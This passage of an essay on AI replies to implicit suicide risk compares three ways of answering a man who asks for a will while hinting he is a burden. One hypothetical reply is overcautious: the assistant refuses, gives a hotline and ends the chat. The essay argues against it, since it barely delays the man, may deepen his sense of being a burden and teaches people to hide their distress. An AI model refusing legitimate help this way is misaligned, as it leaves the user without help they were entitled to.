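A good criterion would have to check for more than advice such as "Keep dangerous items away," which is easy to add to every reply and easy to ignore. Evaluators could check whether the model asked about access in general terms, found somebody who could hold the item, helped the user contact them, and came back to the subject later. They should also mark a model down if it names or compares dangerous items. Clinicians would need to judge some conversations, because an automated judge might reward a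 long list of storage tips that a frightened person would not read.

### Three replies to a request for a will

A man tells an assistant that his wife has left, that he has barely slept for a week and that his children would manage better without him. Then he asks for a simple will leaving everything to them. The remark about his children is an implicit warning sign, but newly separated people also have good reasons to change their wills.

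The assistant could draft the will and put a helpline number at the bottom. That would give the man what he needs if he is only dealing with the separation. But if he is planning to end his life, the assistant would have completed one of his preparations without responding to his remark about his children. Transluce found this pattern in recent models, which did the task and added a referral.

The assistant could instead refuse, give him the number and close the chat. He can find a template on another website in minutes, so the refusal barely delays him. It may also confirm his sense that he is a burden, and nobody has asked whether he is safe. If he was never suicidal, he has learned to leave out his feelings the next time he needs help with a document.

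The assistant would do better to say that it can help with a will, then return to what he said about his children and ask directly whether he is thinking about suicide. If he says yes, it can suggest leaving the will for another day, ask whether there is anything in the house he would feel safer without, and help him text his sister to come over. It should also give him the crisis line and urge him to call emergency services if he might act tonight.

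If he says no, the assistant can help. Even if he is lying, it has only given him a harmless document that he could have downloaded anyway. Sound legal help would also involve other people, because a typed will needs two witnesses in England and in most US states. The assistant could mention this and ask who he would want as witnesses.

No trial has compared these replies. Putting off the will helps directly only if unfinished arrangements deter some people from suicide, which nobody has shown. The third reply is still the best choice because most of its value comes from the question and the sister's visit, and it takes only about a minute of the man's time if he is just getting divorced. If the man returns on Thursday and asks only for the will, an assistant that can recall Sunday's conversation could ask how his week has been before drafting it.
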